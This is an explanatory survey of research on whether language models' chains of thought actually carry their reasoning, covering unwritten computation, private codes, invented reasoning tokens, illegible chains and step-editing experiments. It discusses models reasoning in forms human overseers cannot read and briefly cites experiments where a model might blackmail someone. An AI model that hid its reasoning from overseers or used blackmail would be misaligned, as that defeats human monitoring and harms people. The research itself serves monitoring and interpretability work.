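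Changes to the network's design can have the same effect. The OpenAI study found that some changes improve reasoning without a chain, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the company recently changed its models' architecture to let them compute longer before writing each token. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had found that a second run through the layers largely solved the two-hop problem in their small models. If the number of runs is fixed, the theoretical limits on a single pass still apply, but the model can fit more steps into each pass. Two models with equally long chains of thought may therefore differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they leave unwritten.

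## Whether the meaning of the written words matters

A model may depend on the text it writes without using what that text means to a human reader. The dots that help some models with arithmetic are an extreme case, since they mean nothing. Ordinary-looking sentences could also help a model in ways that don't depend on their meaning.

Written tokens could help in three ways. The model might use the text's ordinary meaning, so that a written 14 stands for 14. It might use the text as a private code, in which the tokens carry different information from what a reader would take from them. Or the text might only allow more computation, as in the computation account.

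Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, illustrate the idea of a private code with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each depends on all those before it:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A program could keep nothing in memory except the list it has written so far. To reach 42, it would first have to write 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. A second program could add ten to each number before writing it and subtract ten when reading it back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and it would reach 42 just as reliably, but anyone who read the list literally would get every number wrong.

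Even the plain list leaves out the multiplications and additions behind each number. Levy and colleagues therefore regard a chain of thought as stored data that the model needs for its next step, rather than a description of its work. They compare the model to someone who can add one word to a whiteboard every ten seconds and then completely forgets what they were doing. That person would write whatever they could use later, including abbreviations nobody else understood. By this argument, a readable chain could be a code, but experiments are needed to find out whether models use one.

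### Search logs from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The models started from random weights and learned only from maze data.

In most of the training data, a search log came before each path. The log recorded a run of A*, a standard algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. It had one entry for each cell the algorithm added to its list of candidates and one for each cell it finished with.

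The rules of A* are exact, so a program can replay a log that a model writes and check every entry. The log is invalid if, for example, it includes a move into a wall, marks as finished a cell that was never on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

For the main comparison, the researchers shuffled the logs among the training problems. Each maze still came with its own correct path, but the log between them described a search of a different maze.

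The experiment used several kinds of maze. "Wilson" mazes have exactly one route between any two cells, while mazes with randomly placed walls can have loops. The caves in the table are open spaces carved out by a random walk, and none of the models were trained on caves.

| Training mazes and logs | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, caves | Correct paths with a valid log, same kind of maze |
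|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no logs | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Wilson, right logs | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Wilson, wrong logs | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| random walls, right logs | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| random walls, wrong logs | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

The models trained on wrong logs did better than those trained on correct logs, even though they never wrote a valid log. The gap was large with random walls, and it remained when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights.

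Reinforcement learning did not make the logs more trustworthy either. On mazes with random walls, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of that model's correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Why the wrong logs did no harm

The path after each wrong log was still the right path for the maze in the question. The log contained no information about that path, so the network could reduce its training error only by working out the path from the maze. It learned to write a plausible log of some maze and, separately, to solve the maze in the question.

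This explains why the wrong logs did no harm, but not why they helped so much compared with no logs. They may have helped because thousands of extra tokens give the network more positions in which to work on the maze. The logs also contain general information about the task, such as which cells are neighbours, so training the network to predict them may have taught it more. Valmeekam and colleagues did not train a model on equally long filler, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

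The models trained on wrong logs may also have done better because a real search is hard to write out. Across all the test mazes, about a third of the logs from models trained on right logs contained malformed entries, compared with 10% or less for models trained on wrong ones. Malformed entries can make a model fail only if it relies on its log.

In a smaller experiment, accuracy on Wilson mazes was 60–65% when between a quarter and three quarters of the training logs were wrong, and higher when the logs were all right or all wrong. The researchers conclude that it matters more for logs to be consistent than correct. Accuracy could also have dropped because models trained on a mixture partly relied on logs that were sometimes irrelevant.

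### Wrong steps in school mathematics

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports a different conclusion. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on artificial word problems of up to 15 operations, such as working out how many organs a salt marsh contains from facts about its manatees and their organs. A program generates each problem along with the quantities each step should use, so it can check the written solution line by line.

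One group trained on solutions to other problems, and another trained on the right solutions with the tokens in the opening sentences scrambled into an unreadable block.

| Solutions in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
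| from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| none | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so solutions from other problems barely helped the model on long problems. On short problems, they were slightly worse than no solution. The 82% average comes mostly from problems with few operations, which a network can solve in its hidden states.

The length of the answers may partly explain the difference. The maze answers were long lists of cells, so those models could still work step by step after an irrelevant log, while the answer here is a single number. But the maze model trained without logs could also write its path cell by cell, and it still did badly.

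The scrambled solutions show that text can be useful without being a valid argument. None of these models wrote a solution that passed the check, but scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did not reduce accuracy. The scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, so later steps could have used them. Heavier scrambling was much more harmful.

Even the models trained only on right solutions sometimes reached right answers through wrong steps. This happened in 0.5% of their correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. In about half of the cases at 23 operations, the algebra and arithmetic were correct, but the solution used the wrong quantity or one that wasn't in the problem. In the salt marsh problem, for example, the number of manatees and the number of salivary glands per manatee are both 21, so confusing them doesn't change the result. Such coincidences are more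 common here than in ordinary mathematics because the problems use only the numbers from 0 to 22.

A solution can also look better planned than it is. The models trained on correct solutions almost never calculated a quantity that the question didn't need. But when Puduppully and colleagues changed which quantity the question asked for and left the rest of the problem unchanged, the models sometimes kept calculating towards the original one. The training questions had always asked for the last quantity in the chain, so calculating towards the end had produced the same steps as selecting what was relevant.

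### Whether to call the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue from results like these that researchers should stop calling the tokens thoughts or reasoning traces. They don't deny that the tokens improve answers, but they say that when a passage makes sense to a reader, this may be accidental, because models learn to imitate human working and training usually rewards only the final answer.

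One of their examples is "aha", which DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes in the middle of a problem. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind, but the only change between the network's previous pass and its next one is that the token has been added to its input. They also object to treating the length of a chain of thought as a measure of effort. On grids with no maze at all, a model trained on mazes often wrote until it ran out of space, and it solved only 5 of 100.

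The practical worry is that seeing a model's reasoning may lead people to trust its answers too much. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers. They recommend checking the answer itself independently.

In place of "thoughts", they suggest thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If *T* is a task and *A* the added text, then *A* is useful when

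$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

This condition doesn't require *A* to be readable, though *A* may still help because of what it means. A correct intermediate result also satisfies the condition, so the formula describes what all three uses of text have in common and can't be used to tell them apart.

The "aha" argument has a similar weakness. The pass after a model writes "3" in the apple problem also differs from the previous one by a single token, and that token may be what the model needs. For a long cup puzzle, describing each step is easier for a language model than guessing the solution, although Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that describing each step should be harder.

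A more serious objection is that the maze models may not resemble large language models. A model trained on billions of sentences has already learned what follows from "all three blocks are on the table", while the maze models learned only from the logs. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it interviewed, on either side of the dispute, accepted that the newest models may not share the failures of smaller ones.

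Valmeekam and colleagues also tested a model that had already learned language. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes, with the logs in English. It found 100% of the paths after training on correct logs, 98.0% with wrong logs and 99.7% with no logs, so the logs were hardly needed. On a different kind of maze, with longer corridors, it found 99.3% with correct logs, 76.6% with wrong logs and 78.2% with no logs. The researchers see this as broadly consistent with their main result, but on these mazes correct logs helped and wrong logs were no better than none. However, Kambhampati and colleagues cite their own work on question answering, in which Llama and Qwen models did better after training on incorrect steps than on correct ones.

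All these experiments changed the text in training. A model trained on wrong logs is likely to learn to ignore them, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model trained on correct logs uses its own. A model may also use a log that fails the validity check, since a single illegal entry among thousands is enough to fail it.

Text can also be good training material for reasons unrelated to how the model uses it later. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training a model on solutions written by a language model can improve its mathematical reasoning more than training it on correct human solutions, even when the machine-written solutions reach wrong answers. Many of those solutions contain sound steps, and their style is closer to what the model being trained would write.

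### Reasoning in invented tokens

If a model doesn't need readable text, it might reason in a shorter language of its own. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, tested this with a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 new tokens, with names such as TOKEN_A, to a model's vocabulary. Before answering, the model writes only these tokens, up to 128 of them.

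The new tokens start with random representations, so the model has to learn how to use them. Training begins with three rounds of a two-stage warm-up. In the first stage, the model sees the question, a written chain of thought, a row of the new tokens and the answer. The tokens in the row are picked at random in the first round, and the model generates them in later rounds. The new tokens can attend to the written chain but the answer can't, so anything in the chain that would help with the answer must pass through the hidden states at the new tokens.

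The second stage drops the written chain. The model generates a sequence of new tokens from the question alone, then trains on that sequence followed by the right answer. Reinforcement learning follows the warm-up, with another language model scoring the answers.

The table compares this with training the same model, Qwen3-8B, to reason in words, also with reinforcement learning. The token counts include the answer.

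| Test | In words: score, tokens | In new tokens: score, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.6, 1,671 | 90.8, 144 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.1, 735 | 58.8, 171 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 58.4, 496 | 60.8, 225 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5, 1,382 | 50.5, 174 |
| AIME 2025 (hard mathematics) | 25.6, 9,343 | 24.4, 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the method kept nearly all of the accuracy with less than a tenth of the tokens. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the model could still reason in words in its answer. It can write at most 128 of the new tokens, so well over 3,000 tokens per problem must have been ordinary answer text. Even the short answers to easier problems sometimes include an intermediate result. Ramji and colleagues also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so they did not compare the method with the long chains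 of a full reasoning model.

The new tokens seem to do more than give the model room for extra computation. A version that put identical "pause" tokens before the answer scored 78.6% on MATH-500, below the original model's 82.4%. Larger vocabularies also generally worked better, up to about 64 tokens, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in each row, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, below the 85.8% of a model trained on answers alone.

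This looks like a private code, although a shuffled row might just confuse the model. A few tokens became much more common than the rest, as some words are in natural languages, but an uneven distribution doesn't show that the tokens have meanings. Nobody has worked out what any of them stands for.

### Text that becomes unreadable

A model's reasoning can also become unreadable without anyone intending it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more readable.

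Reinforcement learning probably caused the hard-to-read text, because DeepSeek-V3, the model that both R1 and R1-Zero came from, almost never wrote it. Chains usually started clearly and became less clear later. Harder questions also produced less readable reasoning.

The strange text could be a code, a side effect of unstable training, or a leftover from training, if tokens that did nothing happened to come before right answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them. When the model had to answer from only the readable parts of its chain, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that it was using the rest. But cutting text out also shortens the chain and breaks up its sentences, which could itself lower accuracy. When the model tried the same question repeatedly, attempts with less readable reasoning were neither more nor less successful.

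Part of the effect may come from how the hosting service runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment using a different hosting service. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no chain scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. If R1 had needed the strange text, that text should have appeared on both services.

Mixing languages is a milder case, since someone who knows both languages can still follow the reasoning. According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), models mix languages mainly in the chain of thought, not in the answer, and do so more on harder tasks. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the mixing of English and Chinese to reinforcement learning. It also found that forcing a model to use one language significantly lowered its accuracy on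 MATH-500. In *x1* (2026), answers in which mixing increased showed larger gains than answers in which it decreased, but by less than one percentage point.

Making the reasoning readable therefore seems to lower performance, but only slightly where anyone has measured it. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language also caused only a slight drop. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that performance worsened when DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero on carefully chosen English reasoning. That retraining changed the data as well as the language, so the drop may have other causes. Forcing a finished model to write differently is also a harsher test than training it to write readably from the start.

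### Changing only the meaning

To find out how a particular model uses its text, an experimenter has to change what the text means while keeping its length and the number of forward passes the same. In the Catalan programs, for example, the experimenter could raise the last number on the list by one just before the program gives its answer.

| How the program uses the list | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
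| as it reads | 14 becomes 15 | 44 |
| as a code with ten added | 24 becomes 25 | 44 |
| only as room for computation | 14 becomes 15 | still 42 |

A reader who took the coded list literally would apply the formula to 11, 11, 12, 15 and 25 and expect 1,024. So a changed answer shows that the content matters, but it shows that the program uses the text's ordinary meaning only if the new answer is the one such a reader would expect from the edit.

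With a language model, the experimenter needs a second edit that changes the wording but keeps the meaning, such as replacing a sentence with a paraphrase of the same length. A model that uses the ordinary meaning should give the same answer, but if it relies on a code that depends on particular words, its answer may change.

When nobody can read the tokens, as with the 64 invented ones, the experimenter can replace them with a sequence of the same length from a similar question, as in Paul and colleagues' Poseidon example. If the model's answer moves towards the other question's answer, the tokens carry information about the problem. The test also requires questions that are too hard for the model to answer without its chain of thought.

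## Changing a written step to see whether the answer follows

Lookup puzzles with invented words suit this kind of edit, because a model can't have learned the answers in training. Suppose the prompt contains three facts:

- The sarn of Velt is Grobin.
- The pell of Grobin is Tamsk.
- The pell of Hudrel is Yorf.

The question asks for the pell of the sarn of Velt. The model writes "Step 1: Grobin. Step 2: Tamsk. Answer: Tamsk." The experimenter changes Grobin to Hudrel, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model uses the written step, it will answer Yorf, the pell of Hudrel.

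An answer of Yorf is strong evidence that the step affected the answer, since a random error would rarely produce that name. If the answer is still Tamsk, the model either didn't need the step or corrected it. Any other answer shows only that the edit disrupted the model's reasoning.

### The first tests

Lanham and colleagues ran early versions of this test in 2023, on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four TVs, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. Another model changed the 24% in the chain to 20%. The first model continued from there and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The edit had clearly changed the calculation, but the researchers counted any change of answer, whether or not the new answer matched the edited chain.

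Inserting a mistake into the chain changed about half of the answers on algebra word problems and 7% on easy science questions, averaged over the places where the mistake could go. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when the chain was truncated, so that the model had to answer from only the first part. How often answers changed had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but inserted mistakes changed more answers there than on any other task except algebra.

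Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, which counts against the idea that the model that wrote the chains was using its wording as a private code.

Larger models depended less on the text. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, the chain changed fewer answers as the models got larger and the sums got easier, probably because a more capable model often has the answer already. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises a related worry about the measure, that larger models may already have the knowledge in the chains stored in their weights.

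### Invented words and known targets

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used puzzles like the one about Velt, with two to six lookups and extra facts as distractors. They wrote 50 puzzles of each length and kept only the runs in which the model answered correctly in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

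They changed each step in two ways. One was the text edit described above. The other was activation patching. In terms of the example, they first changed the fact in the prompt so that the model itself wrote Hudrel at step 1, and recorded its hidden states at that word. They then went back to the original run and inserted those states at one layer, at the position of the word Grobin, which stayed in the text. The original prompt already contained the facts needed to get from Hudrel to an answer, so every change had a known target. For Qwen3-4B, the answer moved to the target this often:

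| What the experimenters changed | Answers that moved to the target |
|---|---|
| the text of the step | 88.2% |
| hidden states at the step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| hidden states at the matching fact in the prompt | 83% |
| hidden states at a random position | 11.3% |
| hidden states at the step, after the model had answered | 0% |

Patching in a name from a different puzzle made the model answer with that name in only 1–15% of cases, so both the position and the content of the patch mattered. Patching the step no longer had any effect by layer 20, probably because information from the step had already reached later positions in lower layers.

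Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often steps are causally effective. On matched steps, text edits moved the answer to the target 11.4 percentage points more often than patches did. In 111 cases only the text edit moved it, and in 14 cases only the patch did. The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for those with two lookups, compared with 6.6 points for those with six.

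But the patch may instead understate the rate, because the word Grobin is still in the input and the layers below the patch still represent it. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of a name. Even patching the original fact reached the target less often than editing the text did, so the method seems to miss some real effects. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also worry that after a text edit the model may simply re-read its altered transcript. By the definition used here, though, a model that re-reads an altered line and acts on it is using that line.

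For Qwen3-4B, the patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 54.8% overall and fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this drop to mean that the weaker model's steps become narration as problems get harder. Some of the drop may simply come from errors in later lookups. After a patch at the first of six steps, the model must make five more correct lookups along a new path, and it had failed to produce a usable run on more than half of the puzzles even without patching. Its text-editing rate was only 9 to 19 points higher than its patching rate, so with six lookups it reached the target less than half the time even when the altered name was visible in the text.

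### Studies that found less use of the text

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, report that answers mostly bypass the text. They replaced the hidden states throughout the chain with states from a run that had no chain, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer dropped. They compared this drop, Δ_chain, with the drop from patching the same number of other positions, Δ_control:

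$$\text{influence} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{chain}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}}{\Delta_{\text{chain}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

They set negative values to zero, so a score of zero means that patching the chain did no more harm than patching other text. The average score was 0.17. Both factual questions scored zero, and the highest score was 0.56, on a logic problem.

The main results come from eight prompts and a model with half a billion parameters, which is thin support for a general claim. The score is also an average over all layers, and one arithmetic problem that averaged 0.08 reached the maximum of 1 at some layers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's effect disappears in the upper layers, so averaging over all layers would have lowered their figure too.

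In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched hidden states from runs with worked examples in the prompt into runs without them. This made the right answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. However, they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the result concerns the examples rather than the model's own steps.

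In a larger study, *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four tasks in which a structured step, such as a checklist, fully determines the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a rubric true or false, then adds up the weights of the true items. If the experimenters flip one of these marks, only one total is correct. In another task, the model writes out the value of each variable as a short program runs, and the experimenters change one of those values.

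Before any edit, the models' answers usually agreed with their own checklists. On the fact-checking task, they agreed in 72% of cases on average, but in only 49% both before and after an edit. The drop averaged 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. Most of it disappeared when an external tool computed the final answer from the checklist.

The results for different sizes of Qwen3 help explain why larger models relied less on their text in 2023 but more in the lookup puzzles. On the rubrics, the smallest model gave the total implied by the edited version 26% of the time, and the largest 83%. On the programs, the rate fell from 26% for the smallest model to 17% for the largest. A model can hardly guess a grade without the rubric, so more capable models use it better. But a model can run a short program from the code alone, and a strong model that does so has good reason to ignore a false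 intermediate value.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so these figures don't cover long chains.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps in the long chains of reasoning models, including several from 2026. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and checked how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. If *s* is the step, *s*′ its altered version, *C* and *C*′ the intact and altered earlier steps, and *y* the original answer, the score is

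$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(y\mid C,s)-P(y\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y\mid C',s)-P(y\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The second term accounts for steps that repeat or check earlier work. Altering such a step may not affect the answer when the earlier work is intact, but the step can still lead to the right answer when the earlier work is wrong. If altering it lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the score is 0.11.

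On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning that the probability moved by an average of at most half a percentage point. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of these low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were checks that looked like sudden insights. For Nemotron, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

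Forcing an answer makes some steps look less important than they are. Early in a chain, the model may give its eventual answer almost no probability whether or not the experimenter changes the current step, so a step that later work depends on can score near zero. Later steps did score higher on average.

### Why the rates differ

The next table compares these results with two others. Kang and colleagues changed numbers in three-digit sums, and *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted one step at a time from finished solutions.

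| Study | Task | What counted as an effect | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | invented-word lookups | the answer moves to the target | 76.9% or 88.2% |
| Kang and colleagues | three-digit sums | the next number fits the edit | 39.3% |
| Jia and Mu | grade-school mathematics | a wrong final answer | 3.9% |
| Jia and Mu | hard arithmetic | a wrong final answer | 64.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | competition mathematics | the score exceeds 0.005 | roughly 40–70% |
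| *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | competition mathematics | deleting the step changes the answer | under 10% |

Deletion gives the lowest rate partly because long chains repeat themselves. If a chain states a crucial number twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both seem dispensable even if the model would fail with both deleted. Deleting other steps may have no effect because they come after the model has settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that stopping the chain at such steps preserved the right answer more often than stopping it at comparable steps elsewhere.

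The difficulty of the problem matters even more. Jia and Mu changed one step in chains that had led to a right answer, then let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The type of edit can't explain this trend. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on easy problems and 64.5% of the time on hard arithmetic. Edits in words, such as a confident false claim, led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time on the easy problems. How much the numbers were changed had little effect.

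These figures count every wrong answer, including those the edit did not imply, and a model near the limit of its ability may answer incorrectly after any change to its written steps. The automated labels also overstated how often the model followed the error on the hard reasoning tasks. In a random sample, human reviewers put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the labels. They still found a higher rate on these tasks than on general knowledge (15%) or grade-school mathematics (0%).

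Training can weaken the pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a reasoning model, gave a wrong answer after only 2.7% to 16.8% of the edits, depending on the task. The model may depend less on its written reasoning, or it may be better at catching errors there, which is also a way of using the text. The experiment can't distinguish well between these explanations. The automated judge classed 4% to 89% of Gemma's right answers as silently ignoring the edit, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions.

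### When the last line gives the answer away

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24." A model that reads a finished solution may copy that number. Damaging the end of the chain then lowers accuracy more than damaging other parts, even if the end contains none of the reasoning that produced the answer.

*The Last Word Often Wins* calls this a format confound and measures it in Qwen 2.5-3B. When the experimenter corrupted the last third of each solution, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 76 points. With the answer line removed beforehand, the same corruption cost only 4 points. A further experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition:

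| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100% correct | 40% correct |
| Wrong steps | 95% correct | 2% correct |

The answer line affected the model's answer far more than the steps did, but only when it came at the end. Qwen 2.5-7B gave a wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer was at the end of otherwise correct solutions, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. The model was about as easily misled by solutions it had written itself.

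The effect shrinks in larger models. In one version of the test, three models of about 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line at least 98% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter model did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The confound is therefore most serious for the small open models that researchers use for most of these experiments.

To control for this, *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends first asking the question without a chain, since we learn little from damaging a chain the model doesn't need. The experimenter should then note where the answer appears and damage the beginning, middle and end separately, with and without the answer line. The pattern reversed on problems written so that the last steps don't state the answer. Corrupting the first third of the chain reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it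 to 70%.

Removing the line can itself cause errors. When a sentence about verifying the calculation replaced it, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence helped, but accuracy before any corruption was still 27%, compared with 61% for the original solutions.

Deleting everything after the edit avoids much of this problem, because the model has to write a new final line. When Jia and Mu did this, early edits caused more wrong answers than late ones (33.5% versus 22.5%).

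The lookup puzzles are only partly protected, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane altered every step, including the last, which already names the answer. The last step makes up half of the steps in a two-lookup puzzle and a sixth in a six-lookup one. If the small model reliably copies its last step but often ignores earlier ones, its answers will follow the altered steps less often as the puzzles get longer, even if it treats each kind of step the same way at every length. Separate rates for last steps and earlier steps would show whether this is happening.

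### How an edit can change what it measures

An edited chain is unusual input. Kang and colleagues altered the text so that 511 was copied as 611 a few words later, a mistake a model seldom makes on its own. The model could still read the correct number earlier in the text. In most of the 60 continuations the researchers labelled by hand, the model openly corrected the error, and in only 3% did it carry the error through to a wrong answer.

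In another 10%, it made the error part of a roundabout but valid calculation. After an edit to 252 + 175, for example, it wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the right total of 427. In the remaining 13%, it worked through the sum with the error and then stated the correct answer. In these last two groups, the model seems to have been justifying an answer it already had, though it may not have done so in the original run, before the edit.

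To test whether an edit changes how the network works, Kang and colleagues controlled its attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier number. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 unedited sums, then edited the second step of other sums and forced the network to use the recorded patterns. Its next number fitted the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the network set its own attention. With patterns recorded from edited sums, the figure was 14.7%, so freezing the attention was not enough to produce the increase.

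The network therefore seems to rely less on a number that doesn't fit, so the ordinary test may greatly understate how much it relies on the number when nobody changes it. Kang and colleagues argue that the tools for measuring a mechanism can make the model switch to a different mechanism. Their own remedy has the same weakness, because running the network on attention patterns from another problem also puts it in an unusual state. The task is also very easy, which gives the model other ways to reach the answer.

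This doesn't require the model to detect that someone has changed its text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models detected such changes with very modest accuracy and had difficulty identifying what had changed. They detected changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own. A model could still give less weight to a wrong sum without being able to report the edit.

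### Letting the model write the replacement

Researchers can avoid foreign text by having the model write a different sentence itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics questions. For each sentence *S* in a chain, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again just before it. From the second group, they used those in which the new sentence *T* had a clearly different meaning, and compared the final answers:

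$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid T)\,\|\,p(\text{answer} \mid S)\big)$$

The function *D*_KL is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they diverge.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the answer, more than those that recalled facts or calculated. When the researchers instead forced an answer after each sentence, as Zhao and colleagues did, calculations had the most influence. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, which is five digits times four, but the answer is 19 because the first 6 needs only three binary digits. A decision to check the result another way could change the answer, and it largely settles the arithmetic that follows. Forcing an answer after each sentence attributes the change to that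 arithmetic rather than to the decision.

*Thought Branches* (2025) compared two ways of replacing sentences in a model's chain of thought, using scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacements written by hand or taken from other models mostly had effects near zero, and the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some sentences they eliminated the behaviour. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the original sentence didn't matter.

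Resampling also can't show whether the final answer depends directly on a sentence, because it changes everything after that sentence and so measures its total influence. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. The study used questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence can easily change the result. On questions that the model nearly always gets right, most sentences would probably score close to zero.

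## Answers settled before the reasoning ends or begins

Researchers can look for the point in a chain of thought after which the answer stops changing, instead of altering a step. Later steps didn't produce the answer, though they may check or explain it. Some answers seem to be settled before the model writes anything.

### Cutting the chain after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, traced how answers form in three open reasoning models, using problems from mathematics, logic and science. They made each model answer with no reasoning, then with only the first sentence of its chain, then with the first two, and so on until the chain was complete. Each time, they closed the reasoning, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer and the probability of its first token. This probability is the model's confidence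 after sentence *i*, written *p*ᵢ. Cutting a chain short has an advantage over editing it, because it doesn't introduce a false step that the model could notice and correct.

As an example, this table uses the earlier problem of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The confidences are invented.

| Last sentence the model sees | Forced answer | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
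| (no reasoning) | 20 | 0.30 | – |
| "Each base-16 digit takes four binary digits." | 20 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| "There are five of them, so 5 × 4 = 20." | 20 | 0.66 | +0.21 |
| "But the first one might need fewer." | 20 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| "6 is 110 in binary, so the total is 19." | 19 | 0.96 | +0.56 |
| "Check: the number is 419,430, between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹." | 19 | 0.98 | +0.02 |

The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most, here the fourth:

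$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

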